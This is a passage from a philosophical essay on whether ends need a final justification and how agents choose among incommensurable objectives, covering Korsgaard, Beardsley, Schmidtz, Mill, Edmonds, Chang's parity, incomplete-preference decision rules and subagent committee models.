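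Hume rejects the question. Once someone has said that money brings pleasure, he thinks it is absurd to ask for a further reason. Even so, a hedonist may have more to say. Someone who asks why pleasure is good may want to know what it is good for, and the hedonist can refuse to answer. But they may instead want to know which feature of pleasure makes it good, and the hedonist can reply that it is how pleasure feels. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that a value can depend on such features even if it derives from no other value.

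Hume's answer is most convincing for pain, because hardly anyone doubts that it is worth avoiding. It is less convincing for a man who wants revenge and says he just does. He can't give a further reason either, but it isn't absurd to ask him for one. Hume would say that once we know all the facts, we must consider the whole situation and see whether we feel approval or blame. This can settle a conflict for one person, but two people who agree on the facts may feel differently, and on Hume's own account reason alone cannot settle their disagreement.

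### Final value and intrinsic value

A thing's value can depend on something else even if people want the thing for its own sake. Korsgaard (1983), in *Two distinctions in goodness*, argues that philosophers often treat two different distinctions as one. The first is between final goods, which we value as ends, and instrumental goods, which we value as means. The second is between intrinsic goods, which have their value because of what they are like in themselves, and extrinsic goods, which have their value partly because of their relation to other things. Similarly, being round is a property that a thing has in itself, while being loved depends on others.

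Korsgaard's example is a beautifully enamelled frying pan, which a cook may value for its own sake, but only because of the part it plays in the cook's life. Shelly Kagan's example is the pen Abraham Lincoln used to sign the Emancipation Proclamation, the 1863 order against slavery. An exact copy would have the same shape and weight but not the same history. If the real pen is good for its own sake because of that history, its value is final but not intrinsic in Korsgaard's sense. Moore's test would not detect this value, because a pen that existed alone would have no history to make it special.

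A defender of Moore can reply that final value perhaps belongs to the whole fact that Lincoln signed the Proclamation with this pen, rather than to the pen itself, and that this fact includes the pen's history. *A Distinction in Value* (1999) describes the older view behind this reply, that valuing a thing for its own sake is the same as valuing it for its internal properties. The disagreement is partly about what kind of thing can have value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the traditional term "intrinsic value" for what Korsgaard calls final value, without assuming that such value depends only on internal properties.

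An end that a person pursues for its own sake may still get its value from something else. The cook may keep the pan on the wall with no further aim, although it would not be worth keeping if it had no place in her life. Aristotle and Hume show at most that a person's aims must stop somewhere, not that the explanation of their value must stop there too.

### Reasons without a final stop

The American philosopher Monroe Beardsley denied that aims need any such foundation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that all value is extrinsic, and that a thing can be valuable because of its relation to something else without anything being valuable for its own sake. He also argued that even if something had intrinsic value, we could not know it, so the idea could play no part in our reasoning. The encyclopedia replies that something might have intrinsic value even if nobody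 could know it. That is true, but an agent can't base a decision on a value it cannot identify.

Beardsley's view faces another problem if an agent has a limited number of aims, because the chain of borrowed value then has to form a circle. Suppose health matters only because it makes work possible, and work only because it pays for things that restore health. Take a unit of health that makes half a unit of work possible, and a unit of work that restores half a unit of health. Then:

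value of health = 0.5 × value of work

value of work = 0.5 × value of health

Health must therefore be worth a quarter of its own value, so both values must be zero. If health also had an intrinsic value of 1, the first equation would become value of health = 1 + 0.5 × value of work. Health would then be worth about 1.33 and work about 0.67.

The result changes if a unit of health makes two units of work possible and everything else stays the same. Health is then worth twice as much as work, and any values in that proportion satisfy both equations, including 2 and 1, 0 and 0, and −2 and −1. A circle can therefore fix the relative value of two things in special cases without showing that either is worth having. Beardsley could answer that value doesn't pass from one thing to another like this. A doctor can judge a treatment by its effect on health without first deciding what health is for.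 But the doctor is then treating health as a stopping point, at least for now.

The American philosopher John Dewey accepted temporary stopping points. He thought that because the world keeps changing, the solution to one problem becomes the source of another, and an end in one situation becomes a means in the next. He therefore considered it a mistake to look for a permanent list of things that are good in themselves. He also thought people should judge an end partly by the means it requires. Someone who wants a large house may decide that a small one would do after learning that the large one would take ten years of overtime.

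This is a sensible account of how people revise their aims, and it doesn't need an endless series of reasons. The person accepts some ends for now, such as sleep and time with the family, and uses them to assess the house. Later the person may question how much sleep matters and use other ends to assess that. If these assessments eventually lead back to the first end, the person now knows more about what it requires giving up. But the person could also have resolved the conflict between the house and sleep by accepting less sleep. Discovering that they can't have both doesn't determine which end to revise. *Rational Deliberation of Ends* proposes that a person should define an end in the way that best fits all their other ends, and extends this to ultimate ends. But two different sets of ends may each fit together well, so the proposal still needs a standard for deciding which is best.

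Schmidtz (2008) offers a more detailed alternative in *Choosing Ends*. He imagines a teenager, Kate, who wants to settle on a career but doesn't know which. He calls settling on a career a maieutic end, from the Greek for midwifery, because a person achieves it by coming to have other ends. Kate decides to become a surgeon in order to have a career, but may later practise surgery for its own sake. Her reason for choosing surgery then differs from her reason for pursuing it. She has already achieved her earlier aim of settling on a career, so surgery is no longer a means to it. This explains how someone can have a reason to adopt a final end without making it an instrumental one.

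Kate should want a career, according to Schmidtz, because it gives her something to live for, which strengthens her will to survive. Her desire to survive starts as an instinct. Once she has found things to live for, she also has a reason to survive, because she needs to be alive to pursue them. Schmidtz acknowledges that this is a circle but thinks it is harmless, since each link is a factual claim about what leads to what. He adds that if every link is justified, nothing about the chain as a whole is left to justify.

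The factual claims rule out some circles. If surgery made Kate so miserable that she stopped caring whether she lived, her circle would fail. But a man who lives for revenge may also have a strong will to survive, and need to survive to get his revenge, so his circle can be as complete as Kate's. Schmidtz says he aims to show how final ends can be rational as choices, not rational in themselves, so this doesn't refute him. But he has answered a narrower question than why one end deserves to decide a conflict.

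Schmidtz's account can still help with some conflicts, because he thinks ends differ in how much they give a person to live for. For example, Kate also loves playing jazz guitar, but her friends find her playing intolerable, while surgery makes good use of her talents. Finding things to live for works much like a higher-level objective. Schmidtz offers no formula for comparing ends this way, and says that when no option stands out, it can be rational to pick one and hope to grow into it.

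### What evolution can explain

Evolution might seem to support intrinsic value without needing a further reason. It explains why creatures have separate drives. Schmidtz suggests that organisms whose only instinct was to replicate would be poor at it, and that they do better if they also want to eat, mate and stay alive. Natural selection could also explain the rate at which an animal trades food for safety, as the drive formula based on long-run survival was meant to do.

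Explaining why a creature has a drive doesn't show that the creature should follow it, though. Natural selection favours drives that lead to more descendants, whether or not the creature or its descendants live well. If having evolved were enough to justify a drive, an impulse to kill a rival would be as justified as an impulse to feed a child. Anyone who says we should follow only the second is using another standard to choose between them.

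The fact that selection favours having more descendants does not by itself give anyone a reason to pursue that result, even though treating it as the intrinsic value would give every drive the same end and avoid choosing among them. For example, it would not give a man a reason to father as many children as sperm banks would allow. He could accept the whole biological account and still sensibly ask whether having more descendants would be good. Moore argued similarly that, however someone defines goodness in natural terms, we can still intelligibly ask whether a thing that fits the definition is good. Philosophers disagree about whether this disproves such definitions, but it does show that the evolutionary account leaves open whether having more descendants is good.

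Schmidtz similarly says that citing the instinct to survive explains in biological terms why we have survival as an end, but doesn't give a reason for having it. Facts about evolution can still help someone who already values survival. They may show that a fear of heights protects against a real danger, or that a craving for sugar once helped people through shortages but now makes them ill.

### Higher and lower pleasures

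Even if one of these arguments succeeded and pleasure were the only thing good for its own sake, an agent would still need to compare pleasures. Suppose one pleasure lasts an hour at an intensity of 6 and another lasts five hours at an intensity of 1. Multiplying intensity by duration gives 6 for the first and 5 for the second. But if the 6 only means that the first pleasure is more intense, we could just as well have used 4, and the second pleasure would then have the higher total. Multiplying only makes sense if we know how many times more intense one pleasure is than the other.

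Mill, who wanted a single standard for deciding between principles, thought that pleasures differ in quality as well as amount. Reading poetry might be better than lying in a warm bath even if the bath gave more pleasure. To find out which of two pleasures is higher, he would ask people who have experienced both. If nearly all of them would refuse to give up one for any amount of the other, that one is the higher pleasure.

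Taken literally, this is a fixed order of priority within a single value, and it has the same drawback as putting safety before food. One more minute of poetry would be worth more than a lifetime of warm baths. Mill's judges could give a less extreme answer in the form of an exchange rate, such as one hour of poetry being worth ten hours in the bath, but they might disagree about the rate. With three pleasures and three judges, majority votes could form a cycle, as they did with the rabbit's burrows.

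Critics of Mill also ask why the judges prefer poetry. If they prefer it because it gives them more pleasure, quality adds nothing to quantity. If they prefer it although it gives them less, they seem to care about something besides pleasure, such as knowledge or beauty, and pleasure is no longer the only intrinsic value. Mill's defenders can reply that quality is a feature of the pleasure itself, as pitch and loudness are both features of a sound, which would keep pleasure as the only thing with intrinsic value. But a hedonist would still have to decide how much quality counts against quantity, just as anyone ranking a quiet, high note against a loud, low one would have to decide how much pitch counts against loudness.

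## Can an agent choose well when its objectives share no measure?

Some pairs of objectives may have no right exchange rate between them, whereas a hedonist who compares a poem with a warm bath assumes that one exists, even if nobody can find it. Edmonds imagines an agent that wants both income and love but cannot meaningfully convert an amount of one into an amount of the other. When one action would bring the most income and another the most love, neither is best overall. Such an agent doesn't have a single ranking of its options, so it doesn't act as if it were maximising any one quantity.

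### The agent chooses anyway

If someone turns down a well-paid job abroad to stay with a partner, an economist may object that they must have converted income and love into one measure in order to decide. Edmonds replies that this follows only if there is no other way to decide, and he points to at least one other mechanism, a network of goals and actions.

The economist could say instead that the choice defines the measure. By staying, the person showed that love was worth more to them than the salary. Edmonds thinks this is circular, because a utility function is supposed to explain the choice. It would be useful only if it also predicted what the person did elsewhere. Suppose they turn down an extra £20,000 a year to stay, but a year later accept a similar post for an extra £10,000. The economist can always say that circumstances changed, but a function revised to fit each choice doesn't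 predict any of them.

Sometimes a single measure passes this test. The exchange rate that Grand and Dill calculated for young salmon predicted how the fish would behave in a further trial. Edmonds allows for such cases in restricted domains but sees no evidence that they are the rule.

Edmonds also considers less direct reasons for assuming a single utility. It is the simpler theory, but simplicity only decides between theories that explain the facts equally well. It lets economists prove attractive results, such as that a market has one equilibrium, but the evidence for many of those results is weak. People put prices on very different goods, but they don't decide everything by price. Firms sometimes swap research instead of selling it, and marriage isn't a financial decision, though it has large financial consequences. An economist might add the other benefits of marriage to the utility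 function, but Edmonds replies that whether they can be added is the point in dispute.

### Does chess prove the point?

Edmonds's main example is chess. Early in a game, players cannot calculate which move will lead to a win, so they use rough indicators, such as how many pieces they have, how many central squares they control and how much time they have left. A player may decide that control of the center is worth a pawn in one position but not in another, or against one opponent but not another. Edmonds thinks the trade-off may differ even when the same position comes up against the same opponent in another match. He concludes that the trade-off results from the decision and doesn't explain it.

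This example is flawed because winning gives the indicators a common measure. Suppose that in a quiet endgame an extra pawn adds 15 percentage points to a player's chance of winning and a safer king adds 2. In a position where the king is under attack, the pawn might add 1 point and the safer king 20. The relative value of the pawn and the safer king changes, but the chance of winning determines it both times, just as the chance of being alive tomorrow determined how much a hungry rabbit should risk for food. Chess programs rely on this when they give a position a single score. If a player weighs the indicators differently when the same position comes up again, she may only have changed her estimate of her chances.

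Edmonds's argument still supports a weaker claim, that an agent may be unable to use a measure that exists. He says that winning is too abstract a goal to guide planning early in the game, and that the trade-offs may vary too much for the player to model them with one function. A firm that is trying to survive has a similar problem with profit, cash flow and customer loyalty. To show that there is no measure at all, Edmonds needs a case like income and love, with no further goal behind them, and there he mostly puts the burden of proof on his opponents.

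### Learning what to aim at

If an agent's utilities have no common measure, the goal of maximising them all can't guide its actions. Edmonds proposes that the agent has to learn its goals by building a rough model of what would serve its indicators. Someone who wants income and love might adopt the goal of finding work in their partner's city. The new goal may serve the original aims only partly, so learning it differs from breaking a large goal into smaller ones.

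Edmonds borrows an example from the philosopher Elijah Millgram in which a soldier wants to reach a certain place, survive and harm the enemy, but finds that reaching the place is impossible. Edmonds thinks it makes more sense to say that the soldier's goals have changed than that reaching the place has lost its utility. An economist could assign zero utility to an impossible goal, but Edmonds objects that "utility" would then have little to do with usefulness.

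He also thinks that learned goals explain why people sometimes switch back and forth between two plans when their circumstances have hardly changed. They may have two equally good models of what to aim at, try each in turn and find neither satisfactory for long. But a person with a single utility function would also switch if the two plans had almost the same value, because tiny changes could alter which plan was better. To tell the two explanations apart, we could make one plan noticeably better and see whether the switching stops.

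### The small-improvement argument

Philosophers use a similar test to argue that two options can fail to be equal even though neither is better. Suppose a graduate has to choose between a career in philosophy and one in law. She learns all she can about both and judges that neither is better. Then the philosophy department offers her an extra £500 a year. She prefers this to its first offer, but still doesn't think it's better than the career in law. If the two careers had been equal to begin with, the extra money would have made philosophy the better choice.

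In *Hard Choices*, Chang sets out the argument for any two options A and B, where A+ is a slightly improved version of A:

1. A is neither better nor worse than B.
2. A+ is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.
4. If A and B were equally good, anything better than A would also be better than B.
5. So A and B are not equally good.

Every step of the argument has to use the same standard, such as how good each option is as a career, because otherwise the improvement might be irrelevant to the comparison. Chang traces the first version of the argument to the philosopher Ronald de Sousa, writing in 1974.

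A critic may say that the graduate doesn't know which career is better. Chang answers with a case where people have special authority over the facts. Someone tastes a lemon sorbet and an apple pie and finds neither tastier. Whipped cream makes the pie tastier, but still not tastier than the sorbet. If the improvement is too slight to notice, Chang says, we can add more cream and a pinch of cinnamon.

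That doesn't fully answer the critic, because people may be better at comparing similar things than different ones. Suppose the pie is really worth 50, the sorbet 52 and the pie with cream 58, and the taster can detect a difference of 5 between two pies but only a difference of 10 between a pie and a sorbet. The taster will then make all the judgments in Chang's argument, even though the three desserts have a complete ranking. Chang allows for a margin of error in such judgments, but adds that people need only be certain enough to act, as when someone is sure enough the kitchen light is off that they don't go back to check. That supports treating the options as unranked in practice, but the taster would make the same judgments whether the ranking was missing or just too fine to detect.

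Another explanation is that "better than" is vague. According to PhilPapers, John Broome argued in 1997 that incommensurability is a kind of vagueness. On this view, the question of whether law is the better career may have no definite answer, like the question of whether a man with thinning hair is bald. Chang objects that if there were no definite answer, it would always be reasonable to pick arbitrarily, so the choice wouldn't be hard. But a choice with no right answer could still feel hard because so much depends on it.

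### Incomparable, or on a par?

Philosophers use the word "incommensurable" in two ways. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, some apply it to options that people can rank but not measure in a common unit. Others, including Joseph Raz, reserve it for options that people cannot rank. The difference matters because an agent can often choose without a common unit. As Chang points out, a lifetime's achievement clearly adds more to a person's well-being than an apple pie does, even though no unit measures how much each adds.

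Raz used the small-improvement argument to argue that some options are incomparable, meaning that neither is better, they are not equally good, and no other comparison holds between them. Chang (2002), in *The possibility of parity*, argues instead that options can be comparable even when neither is better and they are not equally good. Chang calls this fourth relation being "on a par".

Chang uses a chain of small changes to argue that such options are comparable. She starts with a great composer and a sculptor so bad that the composer is obviously the better artist, then considers a series of slightly better sculptors, ending with a great one. If a single small improvement cannot turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, the great composer and the great sculptor must be comparable too. The argument resembles the ancient puzzle of the heap, in which removing one grain of sand never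 seems to stop a heap from being a heap, yet removing enough grains does. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, argues that "comparable with" is vague in the same way as "heap" and that Chang's defense against this charge fails.

Chang thinks parity explains how people can choose rationally between careers or places to live even when their reasons don't favor one option. On her view, a person can commit to one option and so give herself a reason to pursue it. This may describe well what happens after someone becomes a philosopher, but it doesn't explain why she committed to philosophy rather than law, since committing to law would have given her the same kind of reason.

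Parity doesn't provide an exchange rate either. Chang's *Parity, interval value, and choice* offers a proof that no representation by ranges of values can capture the relation. A programmer using ranges might, for example, give a philosophy career 40 to 60 and a law career 45 to 55, and treat the two as on a par because their ranges overlap.

### Choosing with incomplete preferences

Decision theorists can describe an agent like the graduate without deciding whether her options are incomparable or on a par. They call an agent's preferences complete if, for any two options, it either prefers one or is indifferent between them. The mathematician Robert Aumann studied utility without assuming completeness in 1962, and *Partial Utilitarianism* (Danan, 2022) lists later works that also let individuals leave some options unranked.

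A gap in an agent's preferences is different from indifference. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley illustrates the difference with two choices. An agent that is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will prefer one of them if a dollar is added to it. An agent choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still have no preference when a dollar is added to the egg, in which case it has a gap. The agent may choose arbitrarily in both cases, so an observer can't tell from one choice whether it is indifferent or has a gap.

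The usual rule allows such an agent to choose any option as long as it prefers no other option to that one. If a rabbit prefers one place to another only when the first Pareto-dominates the second, the rule forbids the cart track but allows the burrow, the hedge or the meadow. Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, proposes a stricter rule, under which an agent that rejects an option also rejects any option it considers exactly as good. The two rules differ only if the agent's preferences are not transitive. If they are transitive, an agent that prefers A to B and considers B and C equally good also prefers A to C, so the usual rule rejects C too.

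Gambles cause further difficulty. Suppose someone tosses a coin to decide which of two closed boxes gets the egg and which the album, and then adds a dollar to the left box. The left box now offers the same chances as the right one, plus a dollar. But however the coin landed, the agent has no preference between the contents of the two boxes, so a rule based only on the possible outcomes lets it take either. In *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, Francis and Gustafsson argue that the agent should prefer the left box. Repeating the choice supports their view, because an agent that always took the left box would end up with about as many eggs and albums as one that always took the right, plus a dollar each time.

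### The trading trap

Suppose the agent has the egg and the extra dollar. A trader offers the album for both, then offers just an egg for the album. The agent has no preference in either exchange, so it may accept both and end up with the egg but not the dollar. If it tosses a fair coin at each offer, this happens one time in four. But its preferences don't require it to make either trade, whereas an agent with circular preferences would prefer to make every trade in the cycle.

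Thornley suggests that an agent can avoid the trap by never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. An agent that has given up the egg and the dollar will then keep the album rather than take the plain egg. It is no worse off by its own standards, since it doesn't prefer the plain egg to the album.

The rule never makes the agent act against its preferences if those preferences are transitive and the agent knows which offers are coming and can predict its own later choices. Such an agent gives something up only if at least one later outcome, such as keeping the album, is no worse than what it gives up. Suppose the rule then forbade an outcome that the agent preferred to the album. That outcome would be worse than what the agent gave up, so the album would be too, but we assumed that the album was no worse.

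Without foresight, an agent following the rule can be left with no permitted option. If the album burns after the first trade and the trader still offers a plain egg, the rule forbids both accepting the egg and ending up with nothing, because each is worse than the egg and the dollar the agent gave up. The rule also makes the agent's behavior depend on its past and requires it to remember everything it has turned down. An agent that gave up the egg and the dollar for the album must refuse the plain egg, while one that has always owned the album may accept it, although both have the same tastes and possessions.

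If the agent remembers its past choices for long enough, it might eventually behave as if it had complete preferences. In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023), Petersen studies a related rule, under which an agent compares whole plans and rejects a plan if it prefers another that is available now or was available earlier. He proves that an agent following this rule never accepts a sure loss or misses a sure gain, even under uncertainty. If the agent doesn't know what choices lie ahead, its past choices can in effect close some gaps in its preferences, but only when new options appear. The number of mutually incomparable options limits how many gaps can close.

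Petersen argues that when an agent does know what lies ahead, its choice can be predictable without revealing a preference. Suppose a hungry and thirsty mule cannot compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water, and it sets off toward the water. We can now predict where it will stop, but that doesn't mean it preferred water. The rule keeps the mule from wasting its opportunities but doesn't decide between hay and water, since going to the hay would have satisfied the rule just as well.

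### A committee in which every member has a veto

John Wentworth, who studies the theory of AI agents, once proposed modeling an agent with incomplete preferences as a committee that acts only when every member agrees. He concluded that such an agent need not waste anything. Four years later, in *Why Not Subagents?*, he and David Lorell withdrew that conclusion. Their example is a committee of two, named after themselves, that has to share one pizza:

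| Topping | David's score | John's score |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

John vetoes a swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes one from anchovy to pepperoni. The committee therefore has no preference between the toppings in either pair, although both members prefer pepperoni to mushroom. It will never return to a topping it has traded away, because every swap it accepts makes both members better off.

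When each objective has a veto, the outcome depends heavily on where the committee starts. If food and safety each had a veto over a rabbit's movements, a rabbit in the burrow would stay there until it starved, because every place with grass is more dangerous. A rabbit in the meadow would never leave, because every other place has less food. The starting position has much the same role as the outcome without an agreement in Nash's bargaining rule.

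Wentworth and Lorell show that the members can do better by signing a contract in advance. Suppose that, in a hundred evenings, they can swap mushroom for anchovy on ten and anchovy for pepperoni on twenty. With vetoes, they refuse every swap. Under the contract, John accepts all ten of the first kind, and David accepts a random share of the second. The table shows their total gains for three such shares:

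| Share of swaps David accepts | David's gain | John's gain |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 12 | 6 |
| 50% | 10 | 10 |
| 60% | 8 | 14 |

If David accepts half of them, they eat anchovy as often as before, and pepperoni replaces mushroom on ten pizzas. Both members prefer this, so we can tell that the contract is an improvement without comparing David's scores with John's. But the other two contracts are also better than none. David prefers the first and John the last, and this argument gives no way to choose between them. Wentworth and Lorell describe that remaining choice as a bargaining problem.

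They conclude that agents with incomplete preferences have an incentive to complete them. The argument applies whenever an agent prefers one option to another and has no preference between either of them and a third, which is the pattern in a small-improvement case. One weakness they point out is that the members consider only the next swap when they trade, but think far ahead when they sign the contract. Another is that the members must expect the same offers, since otherwise they may not find terms that suit both.

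Petersen's result shows that an agent can also get the gain without first completing its preferences. If it knows it can swap mushroom for anchovy and then anchovy for pepperoni, it can plan to do both because it prefers pepperoni to mushroom.

Such an agent's choices may still imply an exchange rate. If we count David's score twice and add John's, each contract in the table is worth 30, so an agent that adopted any of them would look as if it had used that rate. But the rate comes from the swaps on offer, since going from anchovy to pepperoni lowers David's score by 1 and raises John's by 2. This fits Edmonds's suggestion that a trade-off can result from a decision instead of guiding it, even when the agent wastes nothing.

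### Members of unequal strength

The parts of a person rarely have equal power to veto a decision. Richard Ngo, who studies agents built from smaller ones, mentored the essay *Towards Sub-agent Dynamics and Conflict*, which treats preferences as competing for a person's attention. For example, Bob is a vegan who also wants to be a good family member. His veganism affects his daily shopping and his wish to be a good family member usually doesn't, but the two conflict when his family cooks chicken for Christmas dinner.

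Whichever preference loses may still influence Bob through guilt. If he eats the chicken, he may donate to an animal charity, and if he refuses it, he may make a special effort to be grateful for something else. A veto model leaves this out because it treats each decision as finished once the members have voted. The essay proposes features that a theory should have but doesn't yet offer a mathematical model, so it can't predict what Bob will eat.

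A reader commenting on the essay suggests why some preferences gain strength over time. On the morning after a party, a person who wants to be productive has reason to restrict their future drinking, and their desire to drink is too focused on the present to make them resist. The commenter adds that people often go on drinking anyway, partly because friends and advertising keep renewing the desire. A preference can therefore become strong through patience, habit or other people's influence, but none of these shows that it should take priority.

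### Letting goals and actions settle together

For the mechanism, Edmonds cites "deliberative coherence", a model by the philosophers Paul Thagard and Elijah Millgram. The model represents goals and actions as points in a network. An action supports the goals it would help to achieve, and actions that a person cannot perform together inhibit each other. Each point has an activation, a number representing how strongly it is favored. Activation spreads along the links until the numbers stop changing, and the person adopts the actions that remain active.

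The following small network is an illustration with invented numbers. A person wants income and love, and can take a job abroad or stay at home. The links give each point a target strength:

income = 0.6 + 0.5 × job abroad

love = 0.5 + 0.5 × staying

job abroad = 0.5 × income − 0.75 × staying

staying = 0.5 × love − 0.75 × job abroad

Negative targets count as zero. Both actions start at zero, and in each round every point moves halfway to its target. After about twenty rounds, staying has fallen to zero, and soon afterwards the network settles:

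| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Love | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Job abroad | 0 | 0.4 |
| Staying | 0 | 0 |

The person goes abroad. Unlike a weighted sum with fixed weights, the network also changes how much the goals matter, since income becomes more important as the plan that serves it gains strength. This is one way an agent could learn its goals, as Edmonds proposed. The person could also be talking themselves into the job, because part of its final support comes from their earlier leaning toward it.

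The network still uses a common measure, because income and love both have strengths on one scale and the outcome depends on them. If love started at 0.6 and income at 0.5, the person would stay. They would also stay with the original strengths if the link between love and staying were 0.7 instead of 0.5. A psychologist might estimate these numbers from the person's earlier choices, or a programmer might just enter them. The psychologist could then predict what the person will do, but neither method explains why love should start below income.

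### Making the ends more specific

The philosopher Henry Richardson proposed that people can often resolve a conflict between their ends by making those ends more specific until they fit together. "Income" and "love" are too vague to show whether they conflict. A person might decide that they want to earn at least £2,500 a month and to live with their partner. If a job abroad pays £5,000 a month and a local one pays £3,000, the local job meets both ends, and the person can choose it without deciding how much love is worth in pounds.

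The specific ends also apply to later choices, so specifying them does more than describe a choice already made. If another local job comes up at £2,000, the person has a reason to turn it down. But specifying an end can also be a way of abandoning it. Someone who redefines honesty as not lying to friends now allows lying to customers. A reasonable safeguard is to require that anything that meets the specific end also meets the original one.

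Both ends can pass that test and still leave the choice open. The same person could have specified income as at least £4,500 a month, enough to buy a house soon, and love as seeing their partner every month. These ends also fit together, but they favor the job abroad. Richardson would have the person consider which version fits best with everything else they care about, such as children, friends and the kind of work they enjoy. That gives them far more to reason about than a choice between love and money alone. But if buying the house fits badly with living together, they have to revise one of the two. Which one they revise will depend on which they were already less willing to give up, and that may come from upbringing and habit.
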